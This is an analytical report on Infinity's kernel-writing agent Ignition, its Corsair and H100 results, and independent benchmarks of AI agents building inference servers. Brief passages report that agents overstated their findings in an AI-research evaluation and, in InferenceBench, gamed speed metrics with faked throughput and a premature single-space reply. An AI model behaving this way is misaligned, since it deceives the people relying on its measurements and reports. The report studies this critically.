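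Training a model on performance data would go further, because developers would adjust the model's weights to make it more likely to write fast and correct kernels. Infinity comes close to claiming this in the funding announcement, where it writes that real-world performance data "trains the next generation of generated kernels." But kernels are ordinary programs and have no weights to train, so the sentence may only mean that the agent receives the measurements before it writes the next version.

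Neither release mentions a training run or names the model behind Ignition. If it is a commercial model, other companies can use it too. Infinity's technical advantage would then come from its tools, saved notes and staff's experience. Much of Ignition's progress would also depend on the company that makes the model.

The results in Infinity's two releases are all about inference, so they don't show that Ignition improves AI research itself, which is the company's boldest claim. A faster kernel lets a model give the same answers sooner, but it doesn't make the model a better researcher. The second release still describes Ignition as researching "the training and inference layers for the next generation of AI systems," and Nixon credits recursive self-improvement with a "scientific breakthrough."

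Faster kernels could still make research cheaper. If running the language model accounts for half of Ignition's costs, making it run 34% faster would cut the total by about 13%, and Infinity could spend the savings on more attempts. This would only work if Ignition's own model ran on Infinity's software. If Infinity rents a model, the provider's kernels determine the speed.

The gains would also shrink with each round. Infinity reports up to 92% of theoretical peak performance for matrix multiplication on Corsair. At that level, even a perfect kernel would be only 9% faster. Larger gains would have to come from elsewhere, such as a model that needs less arithmetic. Designing such a model is much closer to AI research than tuning a kernel is.

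### Can agents invent a training method?

Epoch AI, a research group, tested agents on that kind of research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation called InnovationEval. An agent has to come up with a machine-learning technique that is new to it and improves results as much as one from a recent paper by human researchers that the model has never seen. The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

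The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2%. Their write-ups overstated what they had found. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method.

Epoch didn't test Ignition, and the result is weak evidence of whether Ignition can write good kernels. Owen and Bye say AI can already optimize defined metrics, and a kernel's speed is one. Ignition can run a kernel and quickly see whether it got faster. An agent looking for a new training method has to train a model to test each idea, then work out whether a small improvement is real or luck. It also has far less guidance on what to try. In Nixon's own Omega project, the winning classifier came from a human idea.

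AI as Normal Technology similarly finds that agents have made progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, but concludes from two case studies that they can't yet do open-ended research. This counts against Infinity's broadest use of the term "recursive self-improvement," but not against its use of agents for kernels.

The limits on research may not last long. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that the abilities AI research requires are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Better models would probably improve Ignition, but also competing agents such as VibeServe, in which several agents write a complete serving system for a particular model, chip and workload. Kamahori, Li and colleagues (2026) reported in *Let AI Agents Write Your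 Serving Stack with VibeServe* that, in six case studies, it matched vLLM on a heavily optimized standard setup and achieved speedups of 1.69 to 6.27 times on less common ones.

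## What did Infinity achieve on d-Matrix's Corsair chip?

Infinity got a complete language model, Qwen3, running on Corsair, and d-Matrix confirms it. Infinity also reports that a matrix multiplication reached up to 92% of the chip's theoretical peak within 10 hours of first access to the hardware, and that Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma4 were all running in full within 10 days. Its two press releases don't give tokens per second for any of these models, the figure a buyer of the chip would most want to know.

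### A small amount of very fast memory

d-Matrix is a startup in Santa Clara, California, founded in 2019, that works only on inference. Its $275 million round in November 2025 brought its total funding to $450 million, according to Converge Digest's *d-Matrix Raises $275 Million to Accelerate the Age of AI Inference*. One of its backers is M12, Microsoft's venture fund. Former M12 investors co-founded Touring Capital, Infinity's main named investor, which may be how the two startups met.

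d-Matrix tries risky technology on test chips first. Jayhawk tested the links between separate pieces of silicon, and Jayhawk II tested arithmetic inside memory, as Knight reported in *Raptor chip stacks 3D DRAM to tackle inference memory limits* (2026). Corsair combines both technologies. d-Matrix launched it in November 2024 and announced full production in June 2026, six weeks before Infinity announced its funding (d-Matrix, 2026).

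Corsair is a card that plugs into a server. A GPU fetches weights from separate memory chips, while Corsair "embeds processing components into the memory" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Sudeep Bhoja, d-Matrix's co-founder and technology chief, said in a conference talk, *CORSAIR*, that each card has 2 GB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 TB per second, and 256 GB of external memory with a bandwidth of only about 400 GB per second (Bhoja, 2025). He gave the card's theoretical peak as 2,400 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

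The card can therefore read 2 GB of data from SRAM in about 13 microseconds, while reading the same data from external memory takes 5 milliseconds, 375 times as long. This makes where to put the weights one of the most important decisions in writing software for Corsair.

The SRAM isn't one big store, either. Each card has two packages, and d-Matrix divides them into smaller and smaller units:

| Unit | Number per card | SRAM in each |
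|---|---:|---:|
| Package | 2 | 1 GB |
| Chiplet | 8 | 256 MB |
| Quad | 32 | 64 MB |
| Slice | 128 | 16 MB |

A slice contains two cores. *MLIR Graph Compiler for In-Memory Inference Computing*, a talk by d-Matrix engineers Srivastava, Jain and colleagues, describes each core as having 6 MB for weights and sharing another 4 MB with the other core for temporary results. The whole card therefore has about 1.5 GB for weights and 0.5 GB for everything else. It can hold about 1.5 billion parameters at 8 bits or 3 billion at 4 bits, compared with 2 billion or 4 billion if weights could fill all the SRAM.

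A model that doesn't fit in Corsair's SRAM can run more slowly than on a GPU. At 8 bits, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 8 GB. If one card kept 1.5 GB of the weights in SRAM and the other 6.5 GB in external memory, reading all the weights once would take about 16 milliseconds, which limits a single user to around 60 tokens a second. The same calculation for Nvidia's H100 gives about 420. d-Matrix avoids this by using more cards. A server with eight has 16 GB of SRAM, enough for the whole model.

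### 92% of what?

The 92% figure comes from a single operation, matrix multiplication. In the funding announcement on Barchart, Infinity writes that its agents reached "up to 92%" by splitting matrix multiplications across all 32 of Corsair's compute units, almost certainly the 32 quads. Later in the release, Infinity gives the figure as 92% of the chip's "theoretical peak performance," omitting "up to" and any mention of matrix multiplication. The Next Web repeated this shorter version, which sounds as if the chip ran AI models at 92% of its top speed.

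With 8-bit numbers, 92% of peak would be about 2,200 trillion operations a second. That is a strong result after 10 hours, since well-tuned GPU kernels often stay below 80% of peak. However, Corsair's design should make a high share of peak easier to reach, because the weights are stored next to the circuits that do the arithmetic.

The test probably didn't resemble a chatbot answering one person. Corsair can read about 150 trillion 8-bit weights a second, and each weight takes part in two operations per token. With one token at a time, the card can therefore do at most 300 trillion operations a second, or 12.5% of its peak. It needs about eight tokens per read to keep its arithmetic units busy, so Infinity must have multiplied the weights by at least that many at once, as a chip does in prefill or when it serves a batch of users. (The H100 needs around 300 by the same reasoning, so a threshold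 of eight is one of Corsair's strengths.)

A complete model uses far less of the chip's peak speed than a good matrix multiplication does. When d-Matrix launched Corsair, it advertised 60,000 tokens a second on one server for Llama3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Each token needs about 16 billion operations, so this comes to about 960 trillion operations a second, or about 5% of the eight cards' combined peak of 19,200 trillion.

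That isn't necessarily a sign of bad software. d-Matrix designed Corsair to give quick replies, and Bhoja expects batches of only 16 to 64 requests, because larger ones would keep users waiting too long. But even with a kernel running at 92% of peak, the speed of the whole model could vary widely.

d-Matrix drew the same distinction two days after Infinity's announcement. In its post on the project, d-Matrix calls measurements of individual kernels useful but writes that "production inference requires the entire model to operate as a coordinated system." The post leaves out the 92% and presents the complete Qwen3 model as the main achievement.

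### Splitting Qwen3 across the card

In August, Infinity published a case study of the Corsair project. The accompanying press release on Barchart lists four ways it divided the work. Qwen3-1.7B, the second smallest of the Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a good example because it fits Corsair's layout neatly. It has 1.7 billion parameters in 28 layers and passes 2,048 numbers per token from one layer to the next.

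Infinity first divided the layers between the card's two packages, which engineers call pipelining. In the example, the first package would run layers 1 to 14 and send its 2,048 numbers to the second, which would run layers 15 to 28. This keeps traffic between the packages low, but with only one user it leaves half the card idle, because the first package can't start on the next token until the second has finished the current one. With two or more users, the packages can work on different requests at the same time.

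Within each package, Infinity used tensor parallelism to split the large matrix multiplications across 16 "gangs." d-Matrix's documents don't use that word, but gangs are probably quads, because each package has 16 quads and both sit between chiplets and slices. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix with 2,048 columns, each gang stores 128 of the columns and computes the corresponding 128 results.

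The next step, attention, consists of several separate calculations, called heads, which run side by side. Qwen3-1.7B has 16 heads in each layer, and each head's query has 128 numbers, which matches the 128 results each gang has. If the columns are divided in the right order, each gang ends up with the query for one head. Infinity says each gang can then compute its head's attention without communicating with the others.

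In Qwen3-1.7B, each pair of heads shares one set of keys and values. Two gangs that don't communicate would each need a copy, so the KV cache would take up twice as much memory.

The gangs also have to add their results together twice in each layer. The first time is after attention, when another matrix combines the results of all 16 heads and each gang can work out only its own contribution to the 2,048 outputs. The second is after the MLP, a block of large matrix multiplications that makes up the second half of the layer. Over 28 layers, that makes 56 rounds of addition for every token.

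Bhoja puts the delay for a message between neighboring chiplets at 115 billionths of a second. If each round needs two messages, one to collect the sums and one to share them, the delays add up to about 13 microseconds per token. Reading all the model's weights at 4 bits, one package after the other, takes about 11 microseconds. Exchanging results could therefore take longer than reading the weights, even with tiny messages and perfectly efficient matrix multiplication. Bhoja warned of this in his talk, writing that for large models "collective latency is drowning out FLOPS," where FLOPS means arithmetic speed.

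Infinity's fourth method, batch parallelism, keeps each user's KV cache in its own slices, so a gang with four slices could work on four conversations without mixing up their data. But if every user gets a fixed amount of space, short conversations will leave some of it empty. vLLM avoids this waste by using small blocks.

### Room for about 10,000 tokens

The weights stay in Corsair's SRAM through both prefill and decode, and everything else has to share what is left.

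Temporary results are easier to fit in memory. When Qwen3-1.7B reads a 1,000-token prompt, the largest temporary array in each layer has about 6 million numbers, which take 6 MB at 8 bits each. Keeping a separate array for each of the 28 layers would take 172 MB, a third of the card's memory for temporary results. But Infinity's software lets the layers use the same space in turn, so 6 MB can be enough.

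The KV cache is harder to shrink because the model uses it until the conversation ends. At 4 bits, the weights of Qwen3-1.7B take up about 0.85 GB. If the cache filled the remaining SRAM and each gang kept its own copy of the keys and values at 8 bits, it would hold roughly 10,000 tokens, enough for four users with about 2,500 each. The real number would be lower because temporary results also take up some of the space.

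Corsair's external memory could hold many more conversations than its SRAM, and d-Matrix intends it partly for KV caches that are not in active use. But reading a cache from there for every new token would be slow. With one short conversation, the software can keep everything in SRAM, while a busy service with long documents would soon run out of it. A speed for Qwen3 on Corsair would therefore be hard to interpret without the number of users and the length of their conversations.

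### Probably one of the smallest Qwen3 models

Qwen3 models range from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, and Infinity didn't specify in its releases which size it used. The description of the work suggests it was one of the smallest.

Only the two smallest models, with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, have 16 heads per layer. The 4-billion and 8-billion versions have 32, so they would need two heads per gang. Infinity may have used "its own gang" loosely to mean that no head is split between gangs.

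The card's memory limits also suggest that Infinity used one of the smaller models. Infinity kept the weights in SRAM and apparently used a single card, since it describes pipelining over "the card's two packages." The 0.6-billion-parameter model fits easily at 8 bits. The 1.7-billion model is slightly too big for the card's 1.5 GB of weight memory at 8 bits but fits at 4. The 4-billion model would need 2 GB at 4 bits, which is all the SRAM on the card. Corsair can also store weights in compressed form, so a model of that size might fit, but only tightly.

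If this inference is right, it is misleading for Infinity to call all three "frontier models." The term normally refers to the most capable models available, and a model with 1.7 billion parameters is small enough to run on a phone. A large model would also have been a harder test, because Infinity would have had to spread it over several cards or servers, where messages take longer. Bhoja says a message takes 400 nanoseconds over the bridge between two cards and 650 nanoseconds through a switch.

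One use for small models on Corsair is as draft models in speculative decoding, where they have to be very fast. Bhoja also argues that AI agents will increasingly use several small models, each for a particular job such as speech or writing code.

### Did the models give the right answers?

Corsair saves space and energy by storing numbers in blocks that share a single scale. Suppose the largest number in a block is 100. With 8 bits per number, the chip can store the block in steps of 1, so 0.3 becomes 0. With 4 bits, the steps grow to 16, so 100 becomes 96 and 5 becomes 0.

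Language models usually lose little quality with the 8-bit version, but the 4-bit version can make them noticeably worse. Someone moving a model to Corsair has to choose a format for each part of it, then check how much quality was lost, for example by running the same tests on the original and converted models.

Neither Infinity's releases nor d-Matrix's post includes such a score. d-Matrix confirms that Qwen3 ran as a complete model and kept its state from token to token, so the demonstration went beyond a few isolated kernels. But a model can run from start to finish and still produce nonsense, as MiniMax M3 did in one faulty setup. Infinity's debugging agent looks for numerical errors, so the company presumably compared Qwen3's results with a correct version, but these sources don't show how closely the two matched.

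A March 2026 test by Gimlet Labs, a startup that researches AI performance, is much easier to interpret. Gimlet ran a 1.6-billion-parameter draft model on Corsair to propose tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and compared this with running the same draft model on a GPU at equal energy use. With Corsair, complete requests finished two to five times as fast in setups designed for quick replies, and up to ten times as fast in others.

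d-Matrix calls this "independent testing" and used the tenfold figure to promote Corsair. The two companies share an investor, Triatomic Capital, so Gimlet isn't a complete outsider. But its result names the models, the comparison and the quantity it measured, so a customer can work out roughly what to expect. From a kernel's share of peak performance, a customer can't.

### What d-Matrix had already built

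Infinity says it wrote "every layer" of the three models from scratch. In the same press release, it calls its partners' hardware and software "a strategic foundation that Ignition supercharges." Both statements could be true if Infinity wrote all of the models' kernels itself but relied on the chipmaker's existing driver to load them and its runtime to launch them.

d-Matrix already had a lot of software for Corsair. Its Aviator software stack was part of the launch in 2024. By August 2025, according to Bhoja, Aviator included an inference engine with paged attention and speculative decoding, and Corsair could run the whole loop of generating tokens without going back to the server's main processor. Aviator also had a runtime, a kernel library, and tools for debugging and profiling.

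Corsair also had a compiler, which Srivastava and colleagues presented in October 2025. The compiler takes a model written in PyTorch and divides it among the quads, so that each one runs the same program on its own share of the data. It then merges operations where it can and decides which results need space in memory. Finally, it assigns places in SRAM, picks Corsair's instructions and puts them in order.

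Several of Infinity's ideas appear in this talk. The d-Matrix engineers pointed out that their way of dividing a model suits attention heads, citing Llama3 8B, which has 32 heads for the card's 32 quads, and GPT-2 Medium, which has 16. They also said that two of the compiler's main challenges are placing data in the memory hierarchy and managing how long each kernel needs its memory. Infinity built MemoryScope to solve these two problems.

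This overlap suggests that d-Matrix's engineers could have told Infinity much of this at the start, which would have saved Ignition a lot of searching. It doesn't mean that Infinity copied anything, because anyone who studies Corsair for long enough will probably conclude that a head should stay within a quad.

However, the compiler was unfinished. The talk ends with three next steps: support for more operations, better performance, and kernel libraries. Infinity says it helped in these areas. A chipmaker with a working compiler but too few fast kernels is a plausible customer for Ignition, and perhaps a more typical one than a chipmaker with no software.

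The most useful comparison would be between Infinity's version of Qwen3 and the one d-Matrix's own compiler produces, on the same card and with the same number format. If Infinity's version were twice as fast, d-Matrix would have a clear reason to keep paying Infinity. If the two were about equally fast, Infinity's main contribution would be the time it saved. Neither company's announcement includes this comparison, and the 92% figure can't replace it without a corresponding figure for d-Matrix's own matrix multiplication.

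### How fast was 10 days?

d-Matrix was cautious about the timing at first. In its July post, it confirmed in its own words that Infinity had gone from matrix multiplications to several complete models. But it introduced the schedule with "According to Infinity," and wrote only of "hours" and "days." By August, chief executive Sid Sheth was willing to say more. In Infinity's second release, he says that "we were able to have models running on production-ready Corsair hardware in days." As the chip's maker, d-Matrix was in a position to know, though it also benefits if customers believe that new models will reach Corsair quickly.

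Infinity counts the 10 hours from when it first had access to the hardware, so the figure would exclude any time it spent beforehand reading manuals, studying the instruction set or writing tools. It compares its 10 days with the "months or years" that engineering teams have historically needed. But those teams often had to create the compiler and runtime as well, while Infinity could use d-Matrix's.

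Corsair had already run a language model in a test that Gimlet published four months before Infinity announced its results. The draft model in that test was about as big as the Qwen3 model that Infinity probably used. Infinity's achievement was therefore to add new language models quickly, rather than to make them possible on Corsair. That is still valuable to d-Matrix, since the most popular open models change every few months. Infinity also got models from two developers running, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, so its method wasn't limited to one company's designs.

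### Corsair next to a GPU

d-Matrix mainly sells Corsair for use alongside GPUs, where the GPUs handle prefill and Corsair handles decode. Satyam Srivastava, who also worked on the compiler, told Knight's outlet that adding a Corsair server to an existing group of Nvidia GPUs can raise their utilization from about 20% to as much as 80%.

Infinity's version of Qwen3 ran both prefill and decode on Corsair. To use it for decode alone, a customer would also need software that moves the KV cache from the GPU to Corsair and converts it to the right layout and number format. Some setups divide the work further. An October 2026 blog post listed in d-Matrix's *Newsroom* is about separating attention from the rest of each layer and splitting the two between Corsair and an H100. In such a system, the chips have to exchange data in every layer, so a delay on either one holds up the other.

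Sheth said Infinity's work would help customers deploy these mixed systems faster. It probably will, because the systems need the decode kernels, but deployment also requires other work.

Customers may soon be able to measure some of this themselves. Infinity says Corsair runs "production-quality inference" through the Infinity d-Matrix Cloud. In November, d-Matrix introduced its own Demo Cloud, which it says people can start evaluating within minutes. If both services offered the same Qwen3 model, anyone could send them identical prompts and compare the speed and the answers.

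d-Matrix's next chip, Raptor, will test how much of the Corsair work Infinity can reuse. Raptor places a layer of DRAM, a denser kind of memory, directly beneath the computing circuits. According to Srivastava, this layer will hold more than SRAM and have ten times the bandwidth of the external memory on today's GPUs. Many models that are too big for Corsair's SRAM should fit, so some of the tricks for saving space will matter less. MemoryScope, on the other hand, would have one more kind of memory to choose from for every array it places.

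## What does a 34% lead over vLLM show?

Infinity's other published result is for Nvidia's H100, a chip that already has plenty of good software. In one day, Ignition wrote an inference engine for Qwen3-8B and raised its throughput from about 1,400 tokens a second to more than 20,000, which Infinity says is 34% higher than vLLM's. Nixon told SiliconANGLE that the test ran on a single H100 and that nobody had independently validated it.

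### 14 times faster than what?

The 14-fold gain is over Infinity's own starting version, which produced only about 1,400 tokens a second. With 8-bit weights, an H100 can give a single user up to about 400 tokens a second, so an ideal engine would reach 1,400 with only four users. vLLM, at roughly 14,900, was already more than ten times as fast as the starting version. Infinity blurs the two comparisons in one line of its release on Barchart, where it writes that it improved throughput by 34% in a single day. The 34% is its lead over vLLM.

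Infinity's custom engine might be faster than vLLM because Infinity built its whole stack for one model, while vLLM has to support more than 100 model architectures on chips from several makers. VibeServe's custom engines only matched vLLM on a standard setup, so a 34% lead on a model as common as Qwen3-8B would be a better result. But a customer with ten models would need ten such engines and have to keep them all up to date.

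### Can an H100 produce 20,000 tokens a second?

Qwen3-8B has 8.2 billion parameters, so each token takes about 16.4 billion operations. At 20,000 tokens a second, that comes to about 330 trillion operations a second, a third of the H100's 16-bit peak of 990 trillion. The result is physically plausible and leaves room for further gains.

This estimate leaves out attention. In a conversation of 1,000 tokens, attention adds only about 4% to the arithmetic, but it adds a lot of memory traffic. Qwen3-8B stores about 147 KB of keys and values per token at 16 bits, so the chip has to read a KV cache of about 147 MB to generate one more token. The H100's memory bandwidth therefore limits it to about 22,700 tokens a second, even if reading the weights took no time. For conversations of 2,000 tokens, the limit falls to about 11,400.

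So if Infinity counted only generated tokens and kept a 16-bit cache, its conversations can't have averaged much more than 1,000 tokens, including the prompts. An 8-bit cache would double that limit. Many chatbot conversations are this short, but a coding agent that reads several files will quickly go past either limit.

Infinity may also have counted prompt tokens, which are faster to process. With prompts of 1,000 tokens and answers of 200, an engine that handles 20,000 tokens a second generates only about 3,300 a second. Counting prompt tokens makes an even bigger difference in SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on H100*, which lists 8,973 tokens a second per GPU for vLLM with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. That figure includes prompt tokens, so only about 1,000 of the 8,973 were generated.

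In the March discussion on Hacker News, Infinity said it had chosen FP8, an 8-bit number format. It believed the gains would hold at 16 bits but hadn't confirmed this. The H100's peak is about twice as high at 8 bits as at 16, so Infinity's engine would be using only a sixth of the 8-bit peak.

If vLLM ran with 16-bit weights, its default for this model, the format alone could explain the whole lead. Suppose 100 users each have a conversation of 300 tokens. To generate one more token for each user, the chip reads 4.4 GB of cache plus the weights, which take 16.4 GB at 16 bits or 8.2 GB at 8 bits. Memory bandwidth limits throughput to about 16,100 tokens a second with 16-bit weights and 26,600 with 8-bit weights, a difference of 65%. Anyone can switch vLLM to 8-bit weights by changing a setting.

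### What a fair comparison has to fix

Infinity's July release and Nixon's comments to SiliconANGLE left out most of what a reader would need to judge the comparison:

| Condition | What Infinity disclosed in July |
|---|---|
| Model and chip | Qwen3-8B on one H100 |
| vLLM version and settings | Nothing |
| Number format | Nothing, though it had mentioned FP8 for its own engine in March |
| Prompt and answer lengths | Nothing |
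| Number of simultaneous requests | Nothing |
| Limit on users' waiting time | Nothing |
| Whether prompt tokens count | Nothing |
| Output quality | No scores, though it had named two tests in March |

The minimum speed required for each user can change total throughput more than the choice of engine does. Running gpt-oss-120b, vLLM reaches the 8,973 tokens a second that SemiAnalysis lists when each user has to get at least 50 tokens a second. When each user has to get at least 200, throughput on the same chip falls by a factor of 3.5, to 2,558, because the chip can serve fewer people at once.

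Developers can choose the end of this range that suits them. For its result of 25,000 tokens a second on Qwen3.5, vLLM tested with 64 to 5,120 simultaneous requests. vLLM said it skipped 1 to 32 because it was trying to maximize total throughput, so the figure doesn't apply to a service with few users. At the other end, Frye got about one request a second from vLLM on a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model with the wait for the first token limited to 300 milliseconds, according to AI Engineer's summary of a talk by Frye. With answers of 1,024 tokens, that is only about 1,000 generated tokens a second.

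vLLM is also not the only free engine. Dilmegani, in *LLM Inference Engines* (2026), compared three of them on an H100, using 1,000 real chatbot prompts and Llama 3.1 8B, a model about as big as Qwen3-8B. At 16 bits, vLLM generated 12,553 tokens a second, LMDeploy 16,132 and SGLang 16,215. SGLang's lead was 29%. If it had the same lead in Infinity's test, Infinity would be only about 4% faster than SGLang.

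The 29% may not hold for long prompts, however. A reader complained in the comments on Dilmegani's article that the test was useless for real tasks because it limited conversations to 8,192 tokens. Ekrem Sarı, who researched the article, defended the measurements for short prompts but agreed that nobody should extrapolate the 29% to long ones. The reader could raise this objection because the article stated the limit. It also listed the engine versions, number format and prompts.

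Infinity could avoid most of these questions by submitting its engine to MLPerf Inference, which has standard workloads, quality targets and deployment scenarios. A newer benchmark, *ServerBench* (2026), scores AI agents' serving systems on revenue relative to cost and counts only service that is fast enough, which is close to what Infinity's customers would be paying for.

### InferenceBench

Infinity's test also lacks a control. An agent worked on the problem for a day, but the test didn't measure how much someone could have gained by trying different settings on free engines. *InferenceBench* (Yeon and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that included this comparison.

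Each agent got one H100 and two hours to build the fastest server it could for the model Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. It had full control of the machine, internet access and no starter code. It could use any engine, change the number format, write its own kernels or build a server from scratch. Yeon and colleagues tested 15 combinations of a model and an agent program, including Claude Code with Anthropic's models and Codex with OpenAI's.

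There were four scenarios. The prefill scenario had prompts of up to 8,192 tokens and measured the wait for the first token. The decode scenario had answers of up to 8,192 tokens and measured the time per token. The throughput scenario had up to 64 simultaneous requests and measured how many the server completed per second. The last scenario combined all three measures, with four requests at a time. Every agent ran each scenario three times.

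A server also had to pass two checks. Its accuracy on 500 multiple-choice questions had to be at least 95% of the original model's, and an AI judge looked for cheating. The score was the speedup over a simple server written in PyTorch. A server that failed a check or didn't work at the end got a score of 1, the same as no speedup.

For comparison, Yeon and colleagues ran three engines at their default settings. They also gave three search programs, none of which used a language model, two hours to tune each engine. One program picked settings at random. The other two, including one called SMAC, used earlier results to decide what to try next.

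| Server | Prefill | Decode | Throughput | Combined | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| vLLM, tuned by SMAC | 4.37 | 15.23 | 46.70 | 5.69 | 11.53 |
| vLLM, random search | 4.21 | 11.34 | 41.81 | 5.42 | 10.20 |
| TGI, random search | 3.98 | 4.20 | 89.00 | 5.97 | 9.71 |
| Best agent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 3.47 | 12.03 | 33.93 | 3.01 | 8.08 |
| vLLM, default | 1.25 | 2.25 | 48.69 | 1.96 | 4.05 |
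| SGLang, default | 1.22 | 1.77 | 51.12 | 2.14 | 3.92 |

Seven of the 15 agents beat vLLM's default settings overall, but even the best agent lost to random search. On throughput, all 15 did worse than the default settings.

The agents knew what to try. They mentioned storing numbers at lower precision in 96% of runs and speculative decoding in 84%, but they rarely tested these ideas properly. They submitted vLLM in 169 of 180 runs, and the typical run tried only one set of non-default settings in two hours. Some agents found a fast configuration and then broke it. Claude Opus 4.6 would have scored 7.77 with the best working servers it found, but the ones it submitted scored 3.89.

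Clearer instructions raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 2.25 to 8.61. Yeon and colleagues told it to measure a baseline, change one thing at a time, log every result and keep the last 15 minutes for checks. They also gave three older Claude models up to eight hours instead of two, but only one improved slightly, and the others did slightly worse.

The agents also cheated, and the judge flagged 11 of the 180 runs. One server reported 118 million tokens a second, which would take about 1,700 times the H100's 16-bit peak, so a calculation like the one for Qwen3-8B would have exposed it. Other cheating was harder to spot. Two agents sent the user a single space before the model had read any of the prompt, which nearly eliminated the wait for the first "token". The answers that followed could still be correct, so a quality test alone wouldn't have caught this.

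These results date from April 2026, and better models have come out since. By mid-June, Claude Fable 5 led a list of 22 models in The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) with 8.74, still below SMAC's result with vLLM.

### When is 34% a lot?

Whether a 34% lead is impressive depends on what Infinity measured. Tuning made vLLM 6.8 times as fast in the decode scenario and 3.5 times as fast in prefill. If Infinity tested with few users against default vLLM, a customer could probably get a much larger gain by tuning vLLM for two hours on one GPU.

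With many users, vLLM's default settings are much harder to beat. In the throughput scenario, SMAC's best settings were no faster than the defaults, and none of the agents found anything better at any point in their runs. Infinity's figure of 20,000 tokens a second requires many simultaneous requests, so its test was probably closer to this scenario. If vLLM used the same number format as Ignition, Ignition achieved a speedup that 15 general-purpose agents could not.

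One difference is that Ignition wrote its own engine, while only one of the 180 runs in *InferenceBench* ended with a custom server. Ignition also had human guidance, which can help a great deal even when humans only choose the engine. When Yeon and colleagues required GPT-5.4 to use TGI, an engine from Hugging Face, its throughput score rose from 25.84 to 61.38, which is 26% better than default vLLM.

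Random search did even better with TGI, scoring 89.00, which is 83% above default vLLM, so an AI agent isn't necessary for a lead of more than 34%. But the TGI score may be too high. The throughput scenario counts completed requests, and the paper names only vLLM and SGLang as supporting the option that forces a model to write full-length answers. If TGI stopped answers early, it would complete more requests without generating tokens any faster.

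The results also make SGLang's 29% lead in Dilmegani's test look less certain, because SGLang was only 5% ahead of vLLM in the throughput scenario at default settings. Both tests used vLLM 0.11.0 on an H100 with a model of similar size, but the SGLang versions, prompts and numbers of simultaneous requests differed. Differences like these changed SGLang's lead by 24 percentage points, which is most of the 34% lead that Infinity reports.

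Yeon and colleagues tested only GPT-5.4 on Qwen3-8B, the model Infinity used. In the throughput scenario, GPT-5.4 made Qwen3-8B run about 44 times as fast as it did on the simple PyTorch server. This doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is better than Ignition, whose gain was 14-fold, because the two started from different programs, and a large speedup means little when the starting program is slow.

### Luminal, Daisytuner and other leads over vLLM

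Luminal, a San Francisco startup, reports a slightly larger lead over vLLM than Infinity does. Before a model starts running, Luminal's compiler makes many decisions that vLLM makes during each request. On gpt-oss-120b with eight H100s, Luminal's chart shows its software at 36,000 tokens a second, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM at 28,000 and vLLM at 26,000, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Luminal's $29.2M Compiler Bet* (2026). Luminal's figure is 38% higher than vLLM's and 29% higher than TensorRT-LLM's.

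Luminal also claims 3.2 times vLLM's speed in a homepage badge, but that figure can't come from the same test. Nexithon Technologies found no batch size, prompt or answer lengths, or accuracy check alongside the chart. Luminal's figure for vLLM works out at 3,250 tokens a second per GPU. SemiAnalysis reports 2,558 to 8,973 for the same engine, model and kind of chip, depending on how fast each user's answer has to arrive, so a reader can't tell whether Luminal's vLLM was well tuned.

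Luminal includes TensorRT-LLM in its comparison, but Infinity's announcement doesn't. Nvidia builds TensorRT-LLM for its own chips, so it is an obvious rival to an engine that runs on an H100.

Daisytuner, a German startup, works more like Infinity. Its software agents test optimizations on real hardware around the clock and save the successful ones in a database. It reports running Qwen 2.5 up to 18% faster than vLLM on an AMD Instinct GPU, but nobody outside the company has tested this, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Daisytuner's €6M Seed Bets the Compiler, Not the Chip, Is the Moat* (2026). The 18% is a best case, and vLLM may also be a weaker baseline on AMD hardware, where its developers tripled the speed of MiniMax M3 in one setup after the model's release.

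Larger companies have made similar claims. Cloudflare reports that its engine, Infire, completes tasks up to 7% faster than vLLM 0.10.0 on an H100 NVL with no other load. This is the smallest of these leads but one of the easiest to check, because Cloudflare named the version and the conditions. Sharma reports in *DFlash* that Baseten's method of speculative decoding makes Qwen3-8B, the model in Infinity's test, 10% to 30% faster than vLLM.

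Many companies report a lead over vLLM, so beating it on one model doesn't seem to be rare. A startup whose engine lost to vLLM would also be unlikely to publish the result, which skews the reported figures toward wins. Infinity's 34% is near the top of these figures, but they come from different models, chips and workloads, so they can't be used to rank the companies.

### A result from one Nvidia chip

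Infinity mainly wants to sell software for chips that lack it, and the vLLM test is no evidence that it can. On an H100, Ignition could use Nvidia's compiler, profiler and documentation, and the model behind it had probably been trained on a lot of CUDA code.

Good results may not carry over even to another Nvidia chip that runs the same programming platform. When Yeon and colleagues had GPT-5.4 produce servers on the older A100 instead of the H100, its throughput score fell from 25.84 to 8.39 and its prefill score from 3.53 to 1.22. They measured each score against a PyTorch server on the same chip, so the A100's lower speed doesn't explain the drop. GPT-5.4 also produced fewer valid servers, 7 out of 12 on the A100 compared with 10 on the H100.

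## How well do AI agents write chip software in independent tests?

Researchers have tested general-purpose AI agents on several chips that hardly appear in the models' training data, and the results support part of Infinity's central claim. On Nvidia GPUs, the best models now write correct kernels for nearly every standard task. On an unfamiliar chip, the same model can fail most of the time, but documentation and the ability to test its code on the chip make up much of the difference. Matching kernels that experts tuned by hand is much harder. None of these tests included Ignition.

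### How KernelBench keeps score

Many later tests build on the 250 tasks in *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025). In each task, a model gets a PyTorch program and has to write kernels that do the same work faster. The programs include 100 single operations, 100 short chains of operations and 50 complete model architectures.

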